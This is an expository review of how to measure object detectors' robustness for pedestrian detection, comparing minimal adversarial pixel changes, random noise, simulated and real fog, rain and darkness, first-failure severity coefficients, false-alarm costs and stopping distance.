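Dividing by clean accuracy can make a bad detector look robust. One version of a detector called FIBER, further trained to find objects from phrases that describe them, scored only 15.5% on clean images and 10.9% on pixelated ones, which gave it a relative robustness of 0.70. The standard version scored 49.5% and 30.8%, but its relative robustness was only 0.62. Pathak and colleagues call such scores abnormally high, because a detector that already fails on most objects has little accuracy left to lose.

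### Random pixels and chosen pixels

A model can fail when a few chosen pixels change but still work when many pixels change at random. In a simplified example, a CIFAR-10 classifier fails on a picture only if ten particular pixels all change, so the smallest altered fraction that causes a failure is about 1%. Ten pixels drawn at random would be the right ten about once in 3 × 10^23 tries. Even changing 35% of the picture at random would include all ten only once in about 36,000 tries.

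Real models have many more weak spots than this, but an attacker who chooses which pixels to change still needs to change very few. Ruan and colleagues fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier by changing an average of 2.62 pixels, or about 0.26% of the image.

A tester could also search for the smallest random alteration that causes a failure, but the size found would depend on the number of tries. More tries can only lower it, and unlimited tries would bring it down to the true minimum, s(x). The fraction of the image at which half of all random alterations cause a failure is a better measure, because extra tries make the estimate more precise without pushing it down.

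Captum, an open-source toolkit for explaining and testing neural networks, has a tutorial that looks for the fewest dropped pixels that cause an error. These pixels aren't random. The tutorial divides a CIFAR-10 picture of a truck into 64 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, removes each block in turn, and records how much the classifier's score for "truck" depends on it. It then blacks out the most important blocks first, adding more until the label changes. The classifier labels the truck a frog once 304 of the 1,024 pixels have gone, or about 30%. (The printed code seems to remove one block more than it reports, which would make the true figure 320.)

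For an ordinary classifier, this number is probably far larger than the smallest fraction of the image that must change, because the method only blacks out whole blocks in a fixed order. It also doesn't measure robustness to random pixel loss. A tester could measure that by blacking out pixels in random order, repeating the test many times with new orders and reporting the median.

The same tutorial does compare average and worst results for another random change, rotation. It rotates each of about 500 pictures 100 times, by random angles of up to 30 degrees. The classifier was right on 57% of the original pictures and 49% of the rotated copies, but it was right on all 100 copies for only 7.5% of the pictures.

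Each number is therefore the answer to a different question:

| Number | Question |
|---|---|
| s(x) for one image | How few pixels could an attacker change to hide this person? |
| Robust accuracy at k pixels | On what share of images would every attack with k pixels fail? |
| Mean s(x) of the worst tenth | How exposed are the people who are easiest to hide? |
| Failure rate with k random pixels | How often would k randomly placed faults cause a miss? |
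| Pixels dropped in order of importance | How much of what the model relies on can disappear? |

For a camera with faulty pixels, the failure rate is the more relevant figure, but it needs careful interpretation because a dead pixel stays in the same place in every frame. An unlucky set of faults could therefore cause repeated misses if people pass through the same part of the view.

### People and networks on speckled images

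Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen pixels in an image to black or white. Its strength is very nearly the fraction of pixels it changes, which makes it the closest random counterpart to a pixel budget.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested networks on images with between 0% and 95% of the pixels replaced by black or white ones, but they had no human results for this kind of noise. Their volunteers instead saw uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and chose among 16 categories after seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. The volunteers were much more accurate than three standard networks. Based on informal comparisons, Geirhos and colleagues expected people to do about as well with black and white pixels.

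A network trained on ordinary photographs scored about 6%, close to chance, on moderately strong noise, whether the noise was uniform or made of random black and white pixels. Training on one kind of noise solved the problem only for that kind. A network trained on black and white pixels still scored near chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two scored only 11% to 14% on the missing one, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it. Robustness to random changes in many pixels can therefore be limited to the kind of noise used in training. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier report on some of these experiments, suggests that networks may treat the noise as part of the object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front.

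Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, later showed 48 children and three adults pictures with 0%, 10%, 20% or 35% of the pixels replaced by black or white ones. The adults' accuracy fell moderately but stayed far above chance even at 35%. Two networks trained on 1.3 million photographs typically scored far below the human level, while networks trained on much larger collections sometimes exceeded it. The test somewhat favoured people, because Huber and colleagues used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments.

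Networks with accuracy similar to people's still made different mistakes. Huber and colleagues measured how consistently two observers made errors on the same distorted pictures, from 0 (the agreement expected by chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). People of different ages averaged 0.36 with one another and only 0.13 with the networks. A network could match people's average accuracy while missing objects that nearly everyone can see.

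Networks trained on noisy images also differ less from people. According to *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (2021), such networks could predict how much noise could be added to each picture before people stopped recognising it. That threshold is the human equivalent of a per-image robustness score, except that it measures tolerance to random changes rather than deliberately chosen ones.

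The best networks have since caught up with people on unfamiliar distortions too. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that the huge collections of web images used to train recent models already contain noise and blur, so models may do well on those distortions because they have trained on them. They designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, and compared 58 models with 19 people. The best model far outperformed the best person when stickers or geometric shapes covered parts of the picture. But people beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that rebuilds the picture from bent vertical lines.

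None of the six distortions replaces random pixels, and none of the studies with human volunteers included "person" as a category. The studies also didn't search for the smallest change that would fool the networks that matched or beat people, so changing a very small fraction of an image could still fool those networks.

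## Whether changed pixels can stand in for fog, rain and darkness

Collecting images of people in thick fog or heavy rain takes time, while a search for the smallest altered fraction needs only ordinary photographs. It would be convenient if that fraction also predicted how well a detector copes with bad conditions. The argument that it does has three steps:

1. Fog, rain and darkness alter the image.
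2. A detector with a high s(x) keeps finding the person after larger alterations than a detector with a low one.
3. So the detector with the high s(x) will keep finding people in worse conditions.

The first step is true. The second is guaranteed only for alterations smaller than s(x). Fog changes almost every pixel, so the guarantee doesn't cover a foggy version of the photograph, and the third step doesn't follow. Detectors with a high s(x) might still tend to do better in fog, but establishing that would require measuring both s(x) and performance in fog for the same detectors.

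### Thin fog and thick fog

A standard way to simulate fog is the Koschmieder model. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that researchers used it to add fog to clear street images and so create a dataset called Foggy Cityscapes. The model mixes the colour of the scene with the colour of the fog:

pixel = scene × t + fog brightness × (1 − t),

where t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. Take a person with a brightness of 100 in front of a background of 150, in fog with a brightness of 200.

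| | Clear air (t = 1) | Thin fog (t = 0.95) | Thick fog (t = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | 105 | 180 |
| Background | 150 | 152.5 | 190 |
| Contrast between them | 50 | 47.5 | 10 |
| Altered fraction | 0% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The fog adds the same amount to the person and the background, so that amount cancels out and the difference between them is 50t. Thin fog barely reduces the contrast, while thick fog cuts it to a fifth. Both change the same fraction of pixels, because only pixels about as bright as the fog keep their values.

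Heavy fog can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy, even if the detector was trained on foggy images. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a drone detector trained this way scored 0.515 on a version of mAP in clear conditions and 0.093 in heavy simulated fog.

Measuring how far pixel values move, instead of how many move, helps only partly. Suppose a clear image contains only two values, 100 for the person and 150 for the background. Brightening the whole image by 80 raises them to 180 and 230, so the contrast stays at 50. Thick fog raises them to 180 and 190, so the contrast falls to 10. The largest change to any pixel is 80 in both cases, which makes the two alterations equal by L-infinity. By L2, the harmless brightening is larger than the fog.

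Fog also affects distant people more. In uniform fog, t shrinks by the same factor with every 20 metres. If t is 0.8 for a pedestrian 20 metres away, it is 0.64 at 40 metres and 0.41 at 80. In the same photograph, the contrast of 50 falls to 40 for the pedestrian at 20 metres and to about 20 for the one at 80.

### How much change people notice

The number of changed pixels is also a poor guide to how different an image looks. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) showed 42 participants photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. The participants strengthened an alteration step by step and stopped when they first noticed a difference. In most trials, each step moved the affected colour values by one level out of 255 towards the middle of the range.

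How much the altered values had to change before people noticed depended on where they were in the image. When 288 red values changed in the cat photograph, the median participant noticed at 62 levels with the changes at random places and at 37 with the changes around the cat's eyes. No fixed number of altered values therefore separated the changes people noticed from those they missed.

Concentrating the change in fewer pixels could make it easier to see. In the panda photograph, participants noticed a change to the red values of 288 scattered pixels at a median of 57.5 levels. When all three colour values changed in 96 pixels, also 288 values in total, the median was 31 levels.

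The comparison most relevant to fog involves much larger areas. Participants noticed a change to a central square, about 11% of the panda photograph, at a median of 6 levels. A change to every pixel covered nine times the area but was harder to notice, with a median of 9.5 levels. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white animal. The change to the whole image moved every value towards mid-grey, which lowers contrast roughly as thin haze does.

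None of the standard distances, including L0, L2 and L-infinity, matched the participants' judgements. L3, which gives large changes more weight than L2 does, came closest, but even it varied considerably. People can notice changes much smaller than those needed to hide a person, so these results don't give a value for e(x), the fraction at which viewers no longer see the person.

### Weather has no target

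A search that changes 20 pixels can adjust 100 numbers, two for each pixel's position and three for its colour. Uniform grey fog over a given scene can vary only in density and brightness. The search can therefore find a rare combination of changes that defeats the detector, while fog is unlikely to produce one. So a detector that fails when 20 chosen pixels change may still do well in fog. Another detector might withstand any change to 5,000 pixels but fail in fog because it depends on strong contrast between people and their surroundings, which fog weakens across the whole image.

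Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a similar difference between adversarial errors and ordinary ones. They used an artificial image classification task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. With almost unlimited training data, the model's ordinary mistakes were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people also found hard. Adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the search could use only images that the task itself could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%. If the same is true of photographs, most failures a pixel search finds are on images that no weather would create.

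Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, mention droplets on the lens and reflections from wet roads as problems for detectors. Droplets are closer to what a pixel budget measures, because each one affects a limited, connected region. The smallest square that hides a person, b(x) or g(x), is therefore a more natural comparison than s(x). But a droplet bends and blurs the view behind it instead of replacing it with a solid colour.

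Darkness and glare cause a different problem, because they can remove information before the camera produces any pixels. Suppose a simple camera records a person as 100 and the background as 150 in daylight. With a four-hundredth of the light, the values would be 0.25 and 0.375, and both would round to 0. Glare that added 160 would raise them to 260 and 310, and the camera would record both as 255, its maximum. In either case the person and the background have the same value, so no detector can find the person in the file. A real camera can lengthen its exposure or amplify a weak signal, but this adds blur or noise. A search for s(x) starts with a finished photograph, so it can't measure how much information the camera has already lost.

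Pettersen and Zhu conclude that an operator can't use robustness to adversarial examples to judge when conditions are safe, because adversarial examples typically don't resemble bad weather or poor light. They borrow the idea of finding the smallest change that makes a model fail, but apply it to weather intensity instead.

### People in real fog, rain, snow and darkness

Results from real roads also show that the altered fraction does little to distinguish between conditions. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images taken from cars and tested them on real images in four other conditions. The table shows how much of its clear-weather score for people each detector lost. The score is average precision, the single-class version of mAP, with an overlap limit of 0.5.

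| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 13.0% | 27.1% | 9.0% | 41.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 10.4% | 24.0% | 10.8% | 35.2% |
| YOLO11m | 10.2% | 23.6% | 10.0% | 34.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.3% | 20.7% | 3.5% | 36.9% |
| DETR | 11.4% | 27.3% | 1.1% | 49.1% |

Fog and darkness both change nearly every pixel in an image, but the detectors lost about a tenth of their score in fog and more than a third at night.

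Some of each loss or gain probably comes from the choice of images. The clear and adverse images come from different datasets, so the streets, cameras and sizes of the people may differ along with the weather. YOLOv8n scored 53.7% for buses in clear weather and 65.6% in fog. Fog is unlikely to have made buses easier to find, and the foggy images contained only 23 buses.

Detectors may also rank differently on resistance to chosen pixels than on resistance to darkness. DETR withstood scattered changes better than Faster R-CNN in the contour tests by Zhang and colleagues, but in the table Faster R-CNN kept more of its score at night. This is weak evidence about the two designs, because the DETR that Mahin and colleagues trained scored only 18.7% for people even in clear weather, compared with 49.5% for Faster R-CNN.

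### Why nearby errors and errors in noise go together

The best evidence for using changed pixels as a proxy for poor visibility concerns random noise, which real cameras produce, particularly in dim light. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a classifier's failures in noise have the same cause as its failures under tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image.

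Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near an image. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The L2 distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33. If values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, the nearest error is therefore about 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is much further away, at 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, because the noise moves all 3,072 values. A classifier that fails on one in a hundred large random changes must also fail on a chosen change more than 20 times smaller.

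Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on ordinary and hardened classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level at which the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction.

They also use a theorem that needs no assumption about the boundary. For any classifier whose error rate μ in noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Worst-case robustness therefore limits the error rate in noise. For example, if σ is 0.1 and most noisy copies are more than 0.5 away from any error, the error rate in that noise must be below about one in 3.5 million.

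So a worst-case distance can predict performance under a natural disturbance. Ford and colleagues also found this link useful for checking defences against attacks. Several published defences had seemed to work only because they made the gradient misleading, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. A test with random noise might have exposed them much earlier.

The link is harder to apply to s(x), because both the formula and the theorem use L2 distance instead of a pixel count. Ford and colleagues also report an exception. When pixels were randomly blackened at a noise strength of 0.2, an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits was right 81.4% of the time, while one hardened against small changes to every pixel was right only 27.5% of the time. They attribute the lower accuracy to the hardened classifier's boundary, which was far from flat.

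### Training that helps with noise and hurts in fog

If robustness to chosen changes carried over to adverse conditions in general, adversarial training should help with fog as well as noise. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures with simulated damage at five levels of severity. The table gives average accuracy for an ordinary classifier, one adversarially trained against small changes to every pixel value, and one trained on moderate random noise.

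| Simulated condition | Ordinary | Hardened | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise, as in dim light | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Blur as if through textured glass | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Changed contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal with noise and blur, made almost no difference in snow, and did clear harm in fog, which grew with severity. In the thickest fog, the ordinary classifier was right on 76.6% of pictures and the adversarially trained one on 44.2%. Under the most severe contrast change, they were right on 85.7% and 55.3%. The adversarially trained classifier was also worse on undamaged pictures, at about 87% compared with 95%, but that explains only part of the gap. In the thickest fog, it kept about half of its original accuracy,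 while the ordinary one kept about four-fifths.

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation based on spatial frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. An image is a sum of broad patterns, which vary slowly across it, like a sky brightening towards the horizon, and fine patterns, which vary quickly, like the weave of a coat. Noise and attacks on ordinary classifiers contain a larger share of fine patterns than photographs do, while fog and contrast loss mostly change the broad patterns. Training on noise or attacks seems to make a classifier ignore fine patterns and depend on broad ones, which fog disturbs.

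Yin and colleagues tested image classifiers on noise of equal L2 strength but different coarseness. When the noise contained only the broadest patterns, the ordinary classifier made less than half as many errors as the ones trained on adversarial examples or noise. When the patterns were fine, those two did far better than the ordinary one.

A change to a single pixel contains every spatial frequency at equal strength, and only a small share of those frequencies are broad patterns. Training a model against changes to a few scattered pixels might therefore act like training on noise, improving results in grainy images and worsening them in fog. This is a guess, since neither group tested models trained this way.

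The frequency explanation is also incomplete. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same mix of broad and fine patterns as fog, and trained a classifier on it. That classifier's accuracy in the thickest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for an ordinary classifier. They suggest that a classifier can't easily learn to ignore broad patterns because those patterns carry so much of the information in photographs.

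Training with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations, worked much better. Accuracy averaged 95% both in fog and under changed contrast, compared with 90% and 82% for the ordinary classifier in the same tests. (Compared with that ordinary classifier, adversarial training lowered accuracy under changed contrast by about 5 points instead of 15.) Yin and colleagues had removed brightness and contrast changes from the mixture, so the improvement didn't come from training on the test condition. A developer who chose between these classifiers by resistance to attacks could therefore easily choose the wrong one for fog.

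More recent results for rain are similar. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, tested classifiers of 14 kinds of traffic sign. In the heaviest of five levels of rain, an ordinary classifier was right on 57.9% of images, and one hardened against small changes to every pixel value was right on 54.0%. They also trained classifiers on images to which a generative model had added realistic rain. Accuracy in the heaviest rain was 66.1% when the added rain was random, and 70.2% when it was the worst rain that a search could find within a mild limit.

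Worst-case search can therefore help with weather if it varies the weather instead of individual pixels. However, it had an advantage over random weather only in rain. In the heaviest snow, both methods reached about 76%.

### The same comparison for detectors

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compared robustness to attacks with robustness to simulated conditions across 61 object detectors. The attacks changed every pixel value slightly, and the conditions included fog, snow, low light, blur and noise. For each detector, the benchmark recorded the lowest mAP under attack and the lowest under any simulated condition at medium severity. The two showed no correlation. Accuracy on ordinary images, however, had a strong positive correlation with the results in simulated conditions.

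This is the most direct evidence against the proxy for detectors, but it has a serious weakness. Nearly all the detectors failed almost completely under a few conditions, including motion blur and one kind of fog, so their worst scores were all close to zero. That leaves little variation for any other measure to predict, and the researchers themselves say that such low scores hardly allow a conclusion. The benchmark also covers objects in general, not just people, and its attacks had no pixel budget. Since the hardened ImageNet classifiers described earlier gained little or nothing under pixel budgets, a test based on s(x) could give a different result in either direction.

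### From simulated weather to real weather

Most of this evidence uses simulated conditions, partly because images of real ones are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites Foggy Driving, a test set with only 101 real images. Simulated fog at least reduces contrast, as real fog does, so it should be a better substitute for real fog than a pixel count, though its accuracy still needs checking.

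Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether simulated conditions can stand in for real ones. They used segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. All the models were trained on the same ordinary street scenes. The researchers compared each model's score on simulated conditions with its score on real images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that the simulated scores predict the real ones perfectly.

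| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds | All four | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average is a reliable proxy for comparing models, but the results for some individual conditions are much weaker. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, is about 75% for snow but only 12% for fog and 7% for night. Simulated frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, because a change in brightness doesn't reproduce headlights, deep shadows or the noise of a camera in dim light.

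Another way to test simulated fog is to train detectors on it and see whether they do better in real fog, as they should if the simulation is close enough. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), a detector trained only on clear images did marginally better in real fog than two trained only on simulated fog. Training on a second foggy dataset, made by a different method, also gave no convincing advantage.

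Even the file format can change a simulated result. When Ford and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers in the thickest simulated fog, training on noise reduced accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6%. On the published version of the same test, which stores the foggy images as compressed JPEG files, it reduced accuracy only from 42.9% to 40.3%. Compression shrank the apparent harm from about 11 points to less than 3. The harm that adversarial training did to CIFAR-10 classifiers wasn't affected by compression, because that test used uncompressed files.

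One possible safeguard is to match the simulation to photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, adjusts its simulated rain and snow until certain image statistics fall within the range of real examples. It doesn't test whether the models rank in the same order in simulated and real weather. Results for segmentation suggest that checking the ranking matters more than matching the images, because the simulated snow that Agnihotri and colleagues used looks different from real snow to a human observer but was still the best predictor in their study.

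## Measuring how severe conditions must be before detection fails

A tester can measure a detector's robustness to fog by finding the smallest amount of fog that makes it fail, rather than the smallest number of changed pixels. Pettersen and Zhu gradually add simulated weather to a photograph and record the strength at which the detector first fails, which they call the first failure coefficient.

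The search is far easier than the search for s(x), because only one setting varies and a few dozen tests cover its whole range. It also measures resistance to fog directly, so the result doesn't rely on the doubtful argument that resistance to changed pixels carries over to weather. However, the simulated fog must be realistic.

### The first failure coefficient

Let φ(x, i) be the photograph x with a condition added at strength i, where 0 leaves the photograph unchanged and 1 is the strongest setting. The first failure coefficient is

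F(x) = min i, over all strengths at which the detector's output on φ(x, i) no longer matches its output on x.

Two outputs match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap by more than a chosen amount. If a detector finds a car at every fog strength up to 57.5% and loses it at 60%, the coefficient is 0.6. The detector's score for a condition is the average coefficient over all the test photographs.

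The definition measures the detector against its own output, not against boxes drawn by human annotators. So a detector that mistakes a signpost for a person, and keeps making that mistake in thick fog, gets a high coefficient.

Pettersen and Zhu used 100 photographs, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO. They added seven conditions in steps of 2.5% with an image-editing library, then ran four detectors on the edited photographs. The table gives the average coefficient for each condition, with the standard deviation across photographs in brackets.

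| Simulated condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0% (18.4) | 61.1% (27.5) | 59.0% (26.1) | 54.2% (25.1) |
| Rain | 62.1% (20.4) | 40.2% (23.9) | 39.4% (25.9) | 40.4% (20.9) |
| Snow | 36.5% (17.8) | 15.1% (17.7) | 19.3% (23.3) | 12.5% (20.1) |
| Shadow | 51.2% (3.8) | 19.5% (21.1) | 20.2% (25.3) | 10.4% (16.0) |
| Sun flare | 84.4% (13.6) | 52.7% (25.5) | 50.4% (29.3) | 54.5% (36.7) |
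| Brightening | 100% (0) | 25.0% (28.7) | 24.0% (31.5) | 16.5% (27.8) |
| Darkening | 98.8% (1.5) | 90.5% (24.2) | 88.6% (24.4) | 88.5% (27.5) |
| Average of the seven | 71.9% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 39.6% |

Faster R-CNN did best in every condition, but the size of its overall lead depends on which conditions the average includes. Brightening alone accounts for more than a third of its lead over YOLOv11s. Faster R-CNN never failed under brightening, even at full strength, so 100% is the end of the scale rather than a measured limit. The gap between Faster R-CNN and Detectron2 is also hard to interpret, because Detectron2 is a software library that includes a version of Faster R-CNN.

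### Fog that thickens and snow that jumps

All four detectors tolerated much stronger fog than snow, but part of that difference comes from the simulation. As the fog grew stronger, the detectors' average confidence fell gradually. With snow, it dropped sharply between 0% and 2.5% and then slowly recovered as the snow increased. Pettersen and Zhu attribute the drop to the image-editing software because it occurred at the same setting for all the detectors. The lowest snow setting seems to change the photograph abruptly, so a low coefficient for snow doesn't mean a detector would fail in a light snowfall.

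The rain results may have a similar problem. Average confidence fell steeply at rain strengths of about 40% and 60%, and the average coefficient is about 40% for three of the detectors and 62% for Faster R-CNN. These averages may reflect where the simulated rain suddenly gets worse more than how much rain each detector can tolerate. The standard deviations are above 20 points, though, so detection must have failed at other strengths in many photographs.

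The recovery in snow also raises the question of whether a detector that fails at one strength also fails at every greater strength. Pettersen and Zhu do not answer it. Suppose a detector loses a pedestrian at snow strengths of 2.5% to 7.5%, finds the pedestrian again from 10% to 60%, and fails at everything above that. The coefficient is 2.5%. A faster search that began at 50% and kept halving the remaining range would give 62.5%, because it would never test the low settings. Pettersen and Zhu avoided this error by testing the settings in order from the lowest up, but they could still miss a failure that occurs only between two steps.

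### Why 70% fog is not a safe limit

Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous beyond 70% fog, the average level at which it failed. But because 70% is an average, the detector must have failed in thinner fog on many of the photographs. If the coefficients followed a bell curve with their standard deviation of 18.4 points, a car relying on the detector would have lost the object in half of these scenes by 70%, about one in six by 52%, and one in twenty by 40%.

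A safe limit has to come from the lowest coefficients, and 100 photographs are too few to establish one. Even if detection never failed in those photographs below a fog strength of 30%, the true failure rate there could still be about 3%. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that the sample is small, and say that setting a limit may require combining the average with the standard deviation.

The test is even less informative about pedestrians, because it scored only the best-recognised object in each photograph. If a nearby car has a confidence of 0.97 and a distant pedestrian has 0.60, the coefficient describes the car. The detector could miss the pedestrian in thin fog and its score would not change. The test can also record a failure when the detector still finds every object. If fog lowers the car's confidence to just below that of a bus, the best-recognised object changes, and this counts as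 a failure under the definition even though both vehicles are detected. Computing a separate coefficient for each annotated person would fix both problems.

The percentages for different conditions aren't comparable either. Apart from Faster R-CNN's perfect score for brightening, darkening looks like the mildest condition, and the detectors' confidence barely changed until the image was 90–95% dark. Pettersen and Zhu conclude that the detectors can work well at night. But a darkened daytime photograph is a poor copy of a real night, and in the real images that Mahin and colleagues used, detectors lost far more of their score for people at night than in fog.

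The choice of photographs matters at least as much as the choice of detector. In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu tested versions of YOLOv5s that a university racing team had trained to find the cones along a track. The version with no training in bad weather averaged 83.9% over the same seven conditions, compared with 43.0% for the ordinary YOLOv5s on the driving and everyday photographs. That 41-point gap is larger than the one between the best and worst detectors in the table.

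Training on simulated weather raised the cone detector's average to 89.6%. Its coefficient for sun flare rose from 65% to 92.5%, but its coefficient for snow fell from 72.4% to below 70%. Two more rounds of training brought no overall improvement. The training and the test used the same seven kinds of simulated condition, so the gains might be smaller in real weather.

The coefficient is useful on a road only if its percentages are converted into physical units. Pettersen and Zhu propose expressing fog as a visibility range and rain as millimetres per hour, which, unlike "70% fog", a driver or a weather station can measure.

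### The false alarms needed to keep a person detected

An earlier study, *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018), measured the damage differently and tested the detection of people. It ran several detectors on images with common kinds of damage and with two more realistic effects, haze and defocus. The images came from two cameras side by side, which reveal how far away each part of the scene is. The simulated haze could therefore be thicker in front of distant people, as real haze is, and the defocus could depend on how far each object was from the distance at which the camera was focused.

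They measured the harm in false alarms. When haze lowers a person's confidence score, an operator can keep the person detected by lowering the confidence threshold, but the detector then reports more people who aren't there. In an invented example, a pedestrian scores 0.9 in clear air and 0.3 in haze:

| | Clear air | Haze |
|---|---|---|
| Highest threshold that keeps the pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.3 |
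| False alarms per image at that threshold | 0.001 | 1 |
| False alarms at 30 images a second | one every 33 seconds | 30 every second |

In the haze, detecting this pedestrian means accepting a thousand times as many false detections. No car could brake for 30 false detections a second, so in practice the detector misses the pedestrian.

In the worst examples Pezzementi and colleagues show for a detector called MS-CNN, moderate blur or haze raised the false-alarm rate needed to detect the person by three to five orders of magnitude. They selected these images because the change was largest, so the figures don't describe a typical pedestrian. The examples still show that a person can go from easy to nearly impossible to detect in conditions where a human viewer sees the scene clearly. Some of the sudden drops in detection followed changes that people could barely perceive.

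Unlike s(x) and the first failure coefficient, this measure doesn't depend on the threshold the tester chooses. A tester could combine it with the first failure coefficient by finding the lowest weather severity at which keeping a person detected requires more than, say, one false alarm per thousand images.

Simulating realistic haze requires distance information, which most image collections lack. Pezzementi and colleagues found that they could sometimes predict a detector's robustness to effects that depend on distance, such as haze, from tests that didn't use distance information.

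### From five fixed levels to measured severity

Most research on detectors in bad conditions has tested fixed levels of damage instead of searching for the level at which detection first fails. *Benchmarking robustness in object detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) made damaged versions of three standard image collections, including the street scenes of Cityscapes. Standard detectors kept only 30–60% of their original performance on the damaged images. Repainting the training images in various artistic styles improved these results considerably.

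Such a benchmark gives the accuracy at each severity level, but it can only show which two levels a detector starts missing a particular person between. If the detector finds a pedestrian at level 2 and misses the same pedestrian at level 3, it could have started failing anywhere in between. The size of that gap depends on how the benchmark's designers spaced the levels.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven the spacing can be. Its benchmark, COCO-Degradation, applies 59 kinds of damage to 5,000 photographs at five levels each. These come from three earlier sources: tests of model robustness, research on how people judge image quality, and studies of camera faults. Two of the sources include "Gaussian blur" with levels from 1 to 5, but they blur the image by different amounts at the same level. The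 same detector could therefore pass "level 3 blur" in one test and fail it in the other.

Becker and colleagues keep the original levels but measure how much each one changes the image. One measure is based on the average squared difference between pixel values, another compares local structure, and a third compares the features that a neural network extracts from the original and altered images. Even within a single source, equal steps in level did not produce equal steps in measured damage, which for some effects rose only weakly or irregularly.

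The same check would probably have revealed the jump in Pettersen and Zhu's snow before they tested any detector. But it can't put fog and darkness on a common scale of difficulty, and Becker and colleagues don't claim that it can.

They also classify damage by its cause, because effects that look alike can behave differently. Motion blur depends on how fast something moves while the shutter is open, whereas defocus depends on the lens and the distance. A detector that withstands artificial Gaussian blur may still fail on either.

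Human eyesight can be used to set a common maximum for these scales. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, strengthened each of 32 effects until they could no longer understand the scene. They took the setting just before that as the maximum and divided the range below it into five equal steps. The top level of every effect is therefore roughly the point at which a person can only just make out the scene. This maximum is the severity counterpart of e(x), the altered fraction at which viewers lose sight of the person, though here the viewers were the researchers, who judged the whole scene.

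Lambertenghi and colleagues found that all 32 effects caused failures in the two driving systems they tested, one that labels every pixel of a street scene and one that steers and controls speed. Neither is a person detector. They also caution that many of the effects don't resemble natural weather.

### Severity measured against stopping distance

For a car, the useful question is whether the detector finds the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, build their test on this question, using stop signs instead of people. At a speed of s kilometres an hour, with a reaction time of r seconds and a road friction of f, they calculate the stopping distance in metres as

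s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f).

The stopping distance is the distance the car travels before it starts to brake plus the braking distance. At 48.3 km/h (30 mph) with a reaction time of one second, it is 25.8 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The car passes the test if the average confidence of five detectors reaches a set threshold while the sign is still further away than the stopping distance.

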